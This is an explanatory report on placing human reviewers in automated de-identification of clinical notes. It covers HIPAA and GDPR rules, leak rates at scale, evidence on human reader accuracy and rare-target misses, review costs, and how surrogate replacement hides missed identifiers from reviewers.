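# Where to Place Human Reviewers in Automated De-identification of Clinical Records

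## How clinical records are de-identified and where a person can check

De-identification means removing the details that identify a patient from a medical record, so that people outside the patient's care can use the rest. Hospitals do it mainly to supply records for research and, more recently, text for training software. Identifying details are easy to remove from a database, where a hospital can delete the surname column, but harder to remove from free text, because doctors and nurses put names, dates and places anywhere in a sentence. Removing them by hand from a large archive costs too much, so hospitals use software. The software misses some of them, so someone has to decide where people should check its work.

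### One note through the pipeline

Take an invented discharge note:

> Margaret Hale, born 14 June 1958, record no. 4471902, lives in Millbrook. Admitted 3 March 2026 after a fall; discharged 11 March 2026. Known Parkinson's disease and Fabry disease. Retired head of the village school. Daughter Ruth will take clinic calls on 555-0142.

It holds eight identifiers: two names, three dates, a record number, a town and a phone number. An identifier is a detail that points directly to a person, as Hale's name does. Dates and towns do this less well because many people share them, but US rules list both for removal and the usual test collections count them, so the software has to find all eight. Fabry disease, which is rare, and the school post are quasi-identifiers, meaning that neither identifies Hale on its own but either might when combined with other details. HHS, the US health department,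 cites an estimate that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents.

At intake, the hospital selects the notes to share and, in a well-built system, retrieves each patient's details from its database. The database has Hale's name, birth date and record number, so the software can search her note for those exact strings. The database probably does not contain "Ruth", so this search would probably miss it.

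Detection marks every stretch of text that looks like an identifier. Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010) reviewed 18 systems in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* and found that most relied on hand-written patterns and on dictionaries of names and places. These rules need little training data and are easy to change, but developers have to anticipate every form an identifier can take. Other systems learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, or prompt a large language model to list them. Developers can also combine these methods. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested the layers of DeidSharp, an open-source toolkit, on intensive-care nursing notes. Fixed patterns alone found 25.7% of the identifiers, a model trained on clinical notes found 87.0%, and a language model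 running on a local workstation found 95.6%. The two models together found 98.7%.

The software then replaces what it has marked with a blank, a tag or a surrogate, which is a realistic invented value. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues at Stanford (2026) released 1,381 real notes with surrogates in place. They replaced names with credible invented ones, encrypted record numbers while keeping their length and format, and moved all of a patient's dates by a single offset of between 3 and 90 days. With an offset of 41 days, Hale would enter hospital on 13 April and leave on 21 April. Both dates are false, but the stay still lasts eight days, which is what a researcher is likely to need.

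The next step is an automatic check of the output. DeidSharp has a "leak guard" that blocks a note if an identifier known from the database survives in it. The whole run also stops if any detector fails, so that a note is not treated as clean because a detector crashed. Burkin's evaluation did not test the leak guard, so how much it catches is unknown. It would catch a surviving "Hale" but not a surviving "Ruth", because only "Hale" is in the database. A language model may not be a good substitute. When Burkin had the model review its own findings to remove false alarms, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

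The hospital releases the notes when it passes them to people or systems not entitled to see the originals. Before release, it can correct a mistake privately, but afterward it depends on every recipient to find and delete the copies.

### Scoring the software

Suppose the software finds seven of Hale's eight identifiers and misses the town. "Millbrook" is then a leak, an identifier that remains in the text after the software has run. Recall, the share of identifiers in the text that the software finds, is seven in eight, or 87.5%. Suppose the software also mistakes "Parkinson" and "Fabry" for surnames. It has then marked nine items, seven of them correctly, so its precision (the share of marked items that are identifiers) is 78%. The two errors are over-redaction, the removal or alteration of clinical content that identified no one. If the software leaves blanks, the researcher loses both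 diagnoses but can see that something is missing. If it uses surrogates, the note may record a false diagnosis, such as "Nolan's disease".

Raising recall usually lowers precision. On 889 identifiers in nursing notes, DeidSharp's most thorough setting missed only 10, but nearly half of what it marked was not an identifier. A more selective setting found 96.5% of the identifiers, with 83.2% precision. Older software shows the same trade-off. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) reported recall of 96.7% and precision of 74.9% for dictionary-based software on the notes they had used to develop it, with an estimated recall of 94.3% on new notes. They also describe an earlier program that kept only common words and terms from a medical vocabulary, which removed names very thoroughly but left the text full of asterisks.

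Recall figures from different studies are not directly comparable, because researchers use different rules for what counts as finding an identifier. If the software marks only "Margaret" in "Margaret Hale", Burkin's main measure counts the name as found because it accepts any overlap. Posada and colleagues require the software to cover 80% of the characters, so they would count a miss. Neamatullah and colleagues score each word separately, so they would count one hit and one miss. All of them score against a gold standard, a set of records marked up by people, who also miss identifiers.

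### What the law requires

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs the de-identification of clinical records. Its privacy rule gives a hospital two ways to de-identify data. The official wording is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, part of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

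The first route, Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 categories that the hospital must remove:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people share them
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses (three categories)
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers (five categories)
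- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers (two categories)
- web addresses and IP addresses (two categories)
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints
- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The list covers relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient, so Ruth's name and number must be removed. A doctor's name may stay in the record.

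Safe Harbor has no error allowance. Read literally, a note that still contains "lives in Millbrook" fails, however well the system performs on average. HHS relaxes this slightly for free text. A listed identifier must be removed if it is recognisable as one, but a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" that might be an address or the site of a car accident may stay. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a record that describes its subject as a former president of the state university. It seems to follow that if a reviewer reads Hale's note and concludes that the school post identifies her, the hospital can no longer rely on having removed the listed items.

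Under the second route, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying someone is "very small", and must document the methods and results. HHS sets no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can obtain. Both of those change, so some experts put a time limit on their certificates. An expert can use a measured leak rate in this assessment, whereas Safe Harbor does not use one. HHS accepts that data from either route carry some remaining risk.

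The GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. Pseudonymised data cannot be attributed to a person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. (*Pseudonymisation*, from the EU's railway agency, ERA, reprints the definition.) If the hospital keeps a table linking an invented "Joan Pryce" to Margaret Hale, the note is pseudonymised. Anonymous data relate to no identifiable person, and the GDPR does not apply to them. Under HIPAA, a hospital can keep a link to the patient and still call the records de-identified, provided that the code it uses does not derive from information about the patient and it does not disclose how to re-identify the records.

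The same note can fall on either side of that line depending on who holds it. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, confirmed that pseudonymised data need not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, has since applied the point to hospitals in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, if a hospital sends excerpts to an independent research institute, the test is whether the institute could identify the patients by means it is reasonably likely to use. If the hospital sends them to a contractor working on its behalf, the test is whether the hospital itself could identify the patients. A leak bears directly on the first case, because an institute that receives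 "Millbrook" next to "retired head of the village school" may need only a search engine to identify the patient.

### A million notes

Suppose a hospital group has one million notes with eight identifiers in each, and its software has 99% recall. The software misses 1% of the eight million identifiers, which leaves 80,000 leaks. If each identifier had the same 1% chance of being missed, independently of the others, the chance that a note had no leaks would be 0.99^8, or about 92.3%. The remaining 7.7%, about 77,000 notes, would contain at least one leak.

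Eight identifiers per note is a fair middle figure. The notes in SHIELD, which Posada and colleagues chose for variety, average 7.4. But the number varies greatly by type of note, and the share of notes with a leak varies with it. The last column here applies the same calculation to other collections, assuming that every note contains the average number of identifiers for its collection.

| Collection | Identifiers per note | Notes with a leak at 99% recall |
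|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes (Neamatullah and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Stanford radiology reports (Posada and colleagues) | 3.7 | 3.7% |
| SHIELD (Posada and colleagues) | 7.4 | 7.2% |
| i2b2 2014, a standard test collection (Posada and colleagues) | 22 | 20% |
| Discharge summaries (Burkin) | 59 | 45% |

The 99% figure is somewhat optimistic. DeidSharp's most thorough setting found 98.9% of identifiers in nursing notes but 95.3% in discharge summaries, and at 95.3% the million notes would contain 376,000 leaks. Almost all of the shortfall in discharge summaries came from names that Burkin had generated to fill unlabelled gaps where identifiers had been removed, so it might do better on real summaries. Of the models Posada and colleagues trained that were small enough for a hospital workstation, the best reached only 88%.

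The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that misses are independent, because they cluster for several reasons. Some categories are much harder than others. The same small model found 94% of dates and 55% of locations, and none of the large language models in that study found more than 66% of locations. Software also transfers poorly between hospitals. The small model found 79% of hospital names in Stanford's notes and 39% in the i2b2 collection. Local habits matter too. Meystre and colleagues mention dates written with full stops, such as 12.20.2001, which a pattern written for slashes misses. A clinic that writes one date this way probably writes them all this way. Finally, a patient's notes share the same names and dates, so software that misses a surname in one note may well miss it in the next.

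All the leaks could instead come from one clinic that wrote 20,000 of the million notes, puts full stops in its dates and serves villages missing from the software's list of places. In a note like Hale's, the software would miss the three dates and the town. Four leaks in each of the 20,000 notes make 80,000, so recall would still be exactly 99%. Only 2% of notes would contain a leak, but each of those would have four, and they would all concern patients from the same few villages.

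### Three places for a person

People can check at three positions along the pipeline.

| Stage | What happens | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Before live notes arrive | Staff run the system on marked-up test notes | **Before the system goes into service** |
| Intake | The hospital selects Hale's note and looks up her details | |
| Detection | The software marks names, dates, places and numbers | |
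| Replacement | Surrogates go in | |
| Output check | Software blocks the note if a known identifier survives | |
| Decision to release | A person reads the note and passes or rejects it | **Before each release** |
| Release and use | Researchers receive the note and work with it | **On a sample**, drawn here or just before release |

The phrase "human review before use" can refer to either of the first two positions, so a hospital that adopts it as policy should specify which it means. It could mean that people test the system on a set of test notes before it goes into service, in which case nobody needs to look at Hale's note. It could also mean review before release, where people check the system's output before anyone uses it, so someone looks at Hale's note.

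Whether people catch the clinic's unusual dates depends partly on where they check. Testers would find the problem only if their test set included notes from that clinic, and the software would get an excellent score on a test set from the main hospital. A person reading every note before release could catch the dates from the clinic's first note onward, but might miss them. A random sample of 500 notes would include about ten from the clinic.

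## Reading every record before release

The most direct response to the leaks in a million notes is to have someone read every note before release. This is attractive under Safe Harbor, which makes no allowance for error. A reader may also notice that Hale's old job identifies her, while software that searches for names and dates would miss it.

Full review makes sense only if readers find a large share of the leaks, their mistakes are mostly independent of the software's, and the hospital can pay for the reading. Independence matters because a reader who misses the same village names as the software adds little. People do find identifiers that software misses, often because they make different kinds of mistakes, but there is very little direct evidence on how well they read notes that software has already cleaned. The cost is easier to estimate, and it is probably too high for a large archive.

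### How much people find

The lowest scores come from nursing notes. Douglass, Clifford and colleagues (2004), in *Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free Text in the MIMIC II Database*, paid 11 junior hospital doctors $50 an hour to mark the identifiers in 2,646 intensive-care notes, with a $200 bonus for the best performer in each group of six. Three doctors read each note independently. Another clinician settled their disagreements, and the team then ran a simple program to look for anything the doctors had missed. Measured against the final version, a single doctor found 81% of the identifiers on average. The worst found 63% and the best 94%. Nearly all of their errors were omissions rather than wrong markings (average precision was 98%).

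Neamatullah and colleagues quote these scores when they conclude that their software outperforms a single human reader. Other studies report higher scores for people. In *Assessing the difficulty and time cost of de-identification in clinical narratives* (2006), reviewers read 262 notes by many kinds of clinician, with the help of search-and-replace, and a second reviewer then looked for identifiers the first had missed. Single reviewers found 95.9% of the identifiers. The notes averaged 7.9 identifiers each, so if the misses fell at random, about 28% of the notes would still contain at least one. Someone working alone at that level would do worse than software with 99% recall. The argument for full review therefore has to be about adding a reader to the software rather than replacing it.

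Two studies compared people and software on the same notes. In *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification*, Deleger, Molnar and colleagues (2012) gave 350 notes from a children's hospital to two people new to the project. These two reviewers found 92.2% and 94.6% of the identifiers, and two programs found 92.9% and 93.7%. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of clinicians mark up radiology and pathology reports from a UK hospital group. The clinicians' recall was 98.6%, against 95.0% for the software with the best balance of recall and precision. The clinicians' figure is probably a little too high, because one clinician was scored against another, so an identifier that both overlooked would not count as a miss.

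Kuo and colleagues also found that whenever the clinicians differed, one of them had not noticed the word. Once someone pointed it out, nobody disputed that it was an identifier. More detailed instructions would probably not have prevented many of these errors, but they may matter more for vaguely defined categories. Deleger and colleagues had a class called "other" for identifiers that fitted nowhere else, and more than half of what one of their readers put in it was not in the gold standard.

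It is hard to say why single readers average 81% in one study and over 95% in others. The nursing notes are full of misspellings and abbreviations, which must make them harder to read. They also contain far fewer identifiers, about 0.7 per note, compared with 7.9 in the 2006 study and nearly nine in the children's hospital notes. If people miss a larger share of identifiers when there are fewer to find, full review will be less effective after software has removed most of them.

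### Whether people and software miss different things

A program that misses one form of identifier will usually miss it every time, whereas a person who knows what a date looks like misses one because their attention slipped.

In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran 480 eye-clinic notes through a program called Philter, and then two ophthalmologists read all of the output. They found ten leaks: the names of seven private clinics, two mistyped dates and an address. One of the dates got past the program because it had a doubled slash, as in "3//2019", but a person can easily read it as a date.

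Software also catches identifiers that people miss. Douglass and colleagues ran a simple program after their doctors had finished, and it found a further 2% of the identifiers, though only 37% of what it marked was correct. In a separate set of notes, one of the programs that Deleger and colleagues tested marked ten identifiers that both people who built the gold standard had missed.

Software with 99% recall leaves 80,000 leaks in the million notes. If the reader's errors were fully independent of the software's, a reader with 81% recall would reduce that to 15,200.

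The nursing notes provide a rough test of whether people miss identifiers independently. If each doctor misses 19% of the identifiers and the misses are independent, two doctors should both miss 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%. Pairs of doctors actually missed 6% on average. Three doctors should all miss 0.7%, but they missed about 2%. Douglass and colleagues had a fourth doctor read some of the notes and found no advantage. So a second reader helps a lot, but some identifiers seem to be hard for everyone to find.

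Laboratory work is slightly more encouraging. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, discuss a standard task in which people look for a letter T among Ls and miss 5–10% of the targets, even though they are in plain view. The misses are largely random, so someone who misses the T in one display is not much more likely to miss it when the same display appears again. A second look should therefore catch most of them. But the Ts in that task are all about equally easy to see, which is not true of identifiers in a clinical note.

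The best available evidence comparing human readers with software is the breakdown by category in Deleger and colleagues. It gives the share of identifiers that each of the two readers and each of the two programs found in the same 350 notes.

| Category | Two readers | Two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 98%, 98% | 95%, 95% |
| Dates | 98%, 98% | 99%, 98% |
| Names | 95%, 98% | 96%, 96% |
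| Locations | 94%, 83% | 55%, 62% |
| Institutions | 86%, 87% | 89%, 85% |
| ID numbers | 85%, 87% | 89%, 93% |
| Other | 66%, 81% | 77%, 72% |

The table suggests that a reader would add most on locations, partly because of how the programs were scored. An identifier counted as found only if the whole phrase was marked correctly, so a program that caught half of an address got no credit. Across the full collection of 3,503 notes, one program's recall on locations was 70% by whole phrase and 94% word by word. When it missed a location, it had usually marked part of it. A reader would often be removing the rest of a partly marked address, which is still worth doing but adds less than the table suggests. The percentages also imply that the sample contained only 47 locations.

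The "other" row is more worrying because people and programs both did poorly there. When an unusual identifier gets past the software, a reader is more likely than usual to miss it too. Scores by category cannot show how much their errors overlap, because two readers with 80% recall might miss the same items or entirely different ones. Overall, the evidence supports the view that human and software errors are partly independent. A reader should do well with typing errors and with local names that are recognisable from context, but less well with identifiers that do not look like identifiers at first sight.

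### Reading text in which leaks are rare

Most of these readers were working on raw notes. Reading notes after the software has run is a different job because so few identifiers remain. Neamatullah and colleagues estimate that their test notes contained about 474 identifiers per 100,000 words before cleaning and 27 afterward. At the pace they give for doctors, 18,000 words an hour, a reader would find an identifier every 42 seconds in the raw notes and every 12 minutes in the cleaned ones.

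Psychologists have studied this kind of task for two decades, although with pictures rather than clinical text. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of simulated cancer screening. The effect can be much larger for very rare items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared, not just to how often any item did. A reader of cleaned notes might similarly stay alert for the surnames that the software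 misses every day and overlook a phone number that appears once in several thousand notes.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare.

How far this carries over to reading is uncertain. People searching a picture have to decide when to stop, and they stop sooner when they expect to find nothing, but someone reading a note can go through it line by line to the end. In some experiments, the misses came partly from pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly out of habit, which is less likely when a reader spends a minute or more on each note. However, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of the displays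 held a target, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. That explanation seems to apply to reading at least as well as to pictures. About 8% of the million notes contain a leak, which is close to the 10% condition.

A direct measurement on cleaned notes would be better, and Neamatullah and colleagues came close to making one. They gave each of 14 reviewers about 130 notes that an early version of their software had cleaned, and offered a reward to whoever found the most leaks. But they were using the reviewers to measure the software, and had no separate count of leaks to score the reviewers against. The software's estimated recall of 94.3% on new notes therefore assumes that the reviewers found every leak. If they found 81% of the leaks, the true recall would be about 93%, and if they found half, about 89%.

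A hospital could test its readers by planting invented identifiers in some of the cleaned notes, mixing these notes in with the rest, and counting how many of the identifiers the readers caught. Planting might also improve the reading. Becker and colleagues had students look for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. When they mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, in with the 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment the students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it. So the planted identifiers would have to resemble the ones that the hospital's software misses. Planting surnames, for example, would probably do little to help readers notice the name of a village.

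Planting test cases may not be the best use of the money, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that in a simulated screening task it did no better than having two people look at each image. Becker and colleagues cite one study finding that double reading reduces the rare-target problem and another finding that it does not. They also list several remedies that failed in the laboratory, including showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at and making them wait before they could answer.

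The order in which people read the notes might also matter. Suppose again that all the leaks come from one clinic, which wrote 2% of the notes. If the hospital shuffles the notes among its readers, each reader finds a leak in about one note in 50. A person who reads all the clinic's notes together finds leaks on almost every page and will soon report that something is wrong with the software. Sorting notes by clinic adds no reading, although none of these studies tested it on clinical text.

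### What it costs

In the 2006 study, reviewers took an average of 87.3 seconds per note. At that rate, one person would need 24,250 hours to read a million notes. With 1,800 working hours in a year, that is 13 to 14 person-years, or about 16 months for a team of ten. If every note needs two readers, these figures double.

Reading time depends on the length of the notes. Neamatullah and colleagues used their software on an archive of about a million nursing notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports, with about 220 million words in total. At an ordinary reading speed of 18,000 words an hour, reading the archive once would take about 12,200 hours. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports how long two people took to mark up Australian pathology reports, which average over 700 words. In one arrangement, the first reader spent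 24.65 hours on 700 reports, or about 127 seconds each.

| Type of record | Hours for one reader, about a million records | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care archive (Neamatullah and colleagues) | 12,200 | 7 |
| Mixed clinical notes (2006 study) | 24,250 | 13.5 |
| Pathology reports (Jonnagaddala and colleagues) | 35,200 | 20 |

The times in the second and third rows include marking identifiers, and a cleaned note has far fewer to mark. The reviewer still has to read the whole note, so the saving may be modest.

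*Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning* describes a program that de-identified 280,785 heart-failure notes, averaging 170 words each, in about 95 hours. At 18,000 words an hour, one person would need about 2,650 hours to read them.

At the $50 an hour that Douglass and colleagues paid, one pass through a million notes at 87.3 seconds each costs about $1.2 million. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many leaks the readers find. The next table assumes that each reader finds 81% of the remaining leaks, independently of the software and any earlier reader.

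| Reader | Leaks found | Leaks left | Cost per leak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64,800 | 15,200 | $19 |
| Second | 12,300 | 2,900 | $98 |
| Third | 2,300 | 550 | $518 |

Both assumptions favour full review. If leaks are so rare that the first reader finds only half of them, 40,000 leaks remain and each leak found costs about $30. The wage figure is also more than 20 years old.

An experiment on raw notes also found a steep rise like the one in the last column, so the assumptions alone don't explain it. Four people independently marked up 100 documents from family practice clinics, and each found 90–98% of the identifiers. The median cost per identifier was $0.71 with a single reader, but each one that only the fourth reader found cost $377. A second reader raised recall to 99% at a reasonable price, and the benefit of adding more readers fell quickly. Teams of three scored between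 99.8% and 100%, partly because the researchers built the gold standard by pooling the four readers' marks, which left out any identifier that all four missed.

A hospital that can afford a second reader must decide how the two should work together. Jonnagaddala and colleagues tried three arrangements, each on 700 reports. The work took 55.2 hours in total when both people read independently and then settled their differences, 37.4 hours when the second person reviewed the first person's marks, and 27.75 hours when software marked the reports first. They recommend the second arrangement for both time and quality, and warn that starting from the software's marks may lower quality.

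That recommendation is for building a gold standard and may not be right for catching leaks. In the arrangement they prefer, the second person spent 4.5 hours on the 700 reports, or 23 seconds on each. Even an experienced annotator like this one cannot properly read a 700-word report in 23 seconds, so the second person must mostly have been checking what the first had marked. That is a poor way to find anything the first person missed. If Kuo and colleagues are right that clinicians differ because one of them overlooked a word, the second person needs to read the whole note, and a hospital should budget for two full readings.

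### Where full review is practical

Full review is practical when there are few notes. At 87.3 seconds per note, one person could read the 480 glaucoma notes in less than 12 hours. A person with 150 working hours in a month could read about 6,200 notes, or two people could each read the same 3,100 notes in half that time. The rate of release matters as much as the total. If a disease registry releases 100 notes a day, each reader needs about two and a half hours a day, which the registry could sustain indefinitely.

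Reading every record was also clearly worthwhile for the glaucoma notes, because Chen and colleagues meant to put them on a public website and could not have recalled a leak later. Their two ophthalmologists went through the notes several times and settled disagreements by discussion. They corrected the ten leaks, then read everything again before declaring the collection clean. Without this reading, the public collection would have contained ten leaks in 480 notes, or one for every 48, including the address and the seven clinic names.

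Specialist knowledge probably helped. One of the clinic names appeared in a remark that the patient was having heart tests there, and the team decided that the name and the medical detail together might identify someone. The ophthalmologists could also see where the program had removed too much. For example, it had deleted "Ahmed", the name of a glaucoma implant, because the word looked like a surname. Over-redaction averaged 6.3 words per note. Full review made the notes safer but no more accurate, because the team left these errors in, judging them too random to correct by hand.

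Nobody knows how many leaks both ophthalmologists missed, because the study had no third reading and no planted leaks. Chen and colleagues call the manual review necessary, but they doubt it would scale to larger collections.

Images need a separate check. Ultrasound machines, for example, often print the patient's name on the picture, and a program that cleans only the file's text fields will leave it there. Someone can look at every picture, or software can try to read the lettering. As with reading notes, volume limits how much people can check, and a single CT scan can contain hundreds of slices. The experiments on rare targets apply more directly to images than to notes because they also involved searching pictures.

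When an archive is too large to read in full, a hospital can limit who receives the notes. Neamatullah and colleagues considered it infeasible for a clinician to review every record, and they did not think their software was accurate enough for open publication. They published the small collection that several clinicians had read, with surrogates in place of the real identifiers, and still required its users to promise not to try to identify anyone. They released the rest of the archive, which software alone had cleaned, only to selected research groups that had signed an agreement.

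## What the reviewer has to see

In these experiments, some readers worked on raw notes and others on notes that software had already cleaned. A hospital has to decide which version to show its reviewers, because even careful reviewers can't report a mistake that is impossible to notice from the text they see.

### Four views of one note

Suppose the software has processed Margaret Hale's note and made the same mistakes as before. It missed "Millbrook", and it took "Parkinson" and "Fabry" for surnames. If it leaves a label wherever it removed something, the reviewer sees this:

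> NAME, born DATE, record no. NUMBER, lives in Millbrook. Admitted DATE after a fall; discharged DATE. Known NAME's disease and NAME disease. Retired head of the village school. Daughter NAME will take clinic calls on PHONE.

"Millbrook" is easy to spot among the labels. The reviewer can also see that something has gone wrong with the two diseases, but not which diseases they were. If the software uses surrogates instead, the same note looks like this:

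> Joan Pryce, born 25 July 1958, record no. 8093316, lives in Millbrook. She was admitted on 13 April 2026 after a fall and discharged on 21 April 2026. She is known to have Nolan's disease and Harmon disease. She is the retired head of the village school. Her daughter Emma will take clinic calls on 555-0178.

"Millbrook" now looks no more real than "Joan Pryce". A doctor might question "Nolan's disease", but a reviewer without medical training probably would not.

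A third option is to show the output beside the original. The reviewer can then see that "Millbrook" appears in both versions and that "Parkinson's" has become "Nolan's", but has to read and compare two texts.

The fourth option is to show only the original, with the words the software marked highlighted and a panel listing what the hospital's database holds about the patient. Highlighted words will go and the rest will stay, so the reviewer can find both kinds of mistake in one text. The panel helps with details that are easy to miss, such as "Hale" misspelt as "Hael" or a record number with no label in front of it. If the database includes Hale's address, the panel would also list Millbrook.

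This last view shows the text the software has marked for removal, but not the finished note. If the software then moved the admission date by 41 days and the discharge date by 14, the reviewer would see nothing wrong on the screen. The view also works poorly for a language model that rewrites the whole note, because the model may change words it never marked.

| What the reviewer sees | Missed identifiers | Clinical text wrongly removed | Faulty replacements and invented text |
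|---|---|---|---|
| Output with labels | Easy to see | The gap shows, but not what was there | Mostly hidden |
| Output with surrogates | Hard to tell from surrogates | Often hidden | Visible only if implausible |
| Output beside the original | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Original with marks and known identifiers | Visible | Visible | Hidden |

Hale's old job is worded the same in all four, so a reviewer has to recognise for themselves that it might identify her. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that replaces 27 categories of detail. People still have to remove unique descriptions, such as a reference to a governor's wife, by hand.

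The evidence on these four views comes from separate experiments with different readers and different notes. It is good enough to rule out one view, but not to measure exactly how much the four differ.

### Leaks among surrogates

Hospitals use surrogates partly because they make leaks hard to see, an approach researchers call "hiding in plain sight". In an example from a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of funded research, labels replace a heart patient's name and age, but the software misses his son's name, "Doug". It stands out because it is now the only name in the sentence. If an invented name and age replaced the labels, "Doug" would attract no attention.

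According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Stanford's hospital system uses software that detects names using a database of known names and replaces them with surrogates, so that if the software misses a name, readers cannot tell it from the surrogates. Staff then check the output manually. They can find leaks reliably at that stage only if they can see more than the output.

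In an experiment published in 2020, researchers measured how well surrogates hide leaks. They took 2,000 clinical documents from each of two healthcare organisations and produced from them two sets of 100 in which surrogates replaced everything that a typical machine-learning program had marked. Four readers, two from the organisation that the documents came from and two outsiders, then tried hard to pick out the real identifiers that the program had missed. On average they found 26.8% of these leaks. Their average precision was 37.2%, so nearly two-thirds of what they picked out was not a leak.

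| Type of leak | Share found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation names | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Patients' names | 23% | 57% |
| Patients' ages | 9% | 37% |

The insiders found 32% of the leaks and the outsiders found 22%. The insiders may have done better because they recognised local clinics and colleagues, but with two readers in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

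These readers acted as intruders, but a hospital reviewer who sees only surrogate output has the same text and the same task. If an intruder cannot tell Millbrook from an invented town, neither can the reviewer. Surrogates are meant to make leaks hard to find, so a hospital that inserts them before review makes the reviewer's search harder. At 26.8% recall, a reviewer reading the million notes would find about 21,400 of the 80,000 leaks and miss about 58,600. They would also raise about 36,000 false alarms, and without the originals they could not tell which alarms were false.

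The four readers could not see the originals, so the 26.8% figure does not apply to reviewers who can. It is also weak evidence of how much of the difficulty came from the surrogates, because nobody read the same documents with labels instead, and some of the leaks may have been hard to find in any form. The junior doctors who averaged 81% were reading different notes, in their raw state. A routine reviewer might also do worse than these four, who knew there were leaks and were trying hard to find them. Even so, the gap is large enough that a hospital should not rely on reviewers who see only surrogates.

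Machines are better than people at finding leaks hidden among surrogates, and Osborne and colleagues report that a machine-learning attack could expose about two-thirds of these leaks. Surrogates therefore protect better against a curious reader than against a determined attacker. They also don't help satisfy Safe Harbor, because a real name that nobody notices is still in the note.

How easily a reader can spot a missed name depends on how the software chooses surrogates. Suppose a note mentions a patient called Sandy seven times and the software misses one mention. Most surrogate software is consistent, so it changes the other six to the same name, say Sara. Anyone who sees six Saras and one Sandy can guess which name is real. Osborne and colleagues tried two alternatives. The random strategy picks a new name for every mention, perhaps Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah and Lin, so Sandy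 looks like another surrogate. The Markov strategy repeats the previous surrogate half the time and otherwise picks a new one, which might give Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria. Because Maria appears three times, the software could also miss Sandy three times without the name standing out.

Osborne and colleagues counted a document as leaking if a real identifier survived in it more often than the most repeated surrogate appeared. They simulated errors in notes from their own hospital system in Alabama, considering only identifiers that could reveal a patient by themselves, such as a name or record number. At a simulated miss rate of one in 1,000 of these identifiers, 27.1% of documents leaked with consistent surrogates and 0.1% with the Markov strategy. No people read the notes, so these percentages don't measure what a reader would notice.

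If the Markov strategy does work as well on people, it will make output-only review even less useful. A reviewer can look for the one name that does not fit when surrogates are consistent, but the Markov strategy fills every note with such names.

Inconsistent dates sometimes reveal a leak. If the software moves Hale's discharge date by 41 days but misses her admission date, she appears to have spent 49 days in hospital after a fall, and a careful reviewer might question that. But this check would fail on notes from the clinic that writes its dates with full stops, because the software leaves all three real dates unchanged and they remain consistent.

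The simplest solution is to have people review the note before the software inserts the surrogates. They can check the marks while the real values are still there, and the software can replace those values afterward. The notes that recipients get are as well protected as before. The hospital still needs to check some finished notes for faulty replacements, but software can do part of that work, for example by confirming that all of a patient's dates moved by the same number of days.

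### Starting from the software's marks

When software marks suspected identifiers in the original record before a person reads it, the reviewer accepts the correct marks, deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. Pre-marking can save time and raise recall, but reviewers may come to trust the marks and stop reading the unmarked text carefully.

The more favourable evidence comes from CardiacAI, a collection of heart patients' records from hospitals in New South Wales. In *Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning*, an experienced health data analyst marked up 100 notes unaided and then 100 that a model had already marked. The model had been trained on 400 other notes from the same collection.

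| | Unaided | Pre-marked |
|---|---|---|
| Words read | 30,610 | 32,004 |
| Time | 98 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Recall | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 99.6% |

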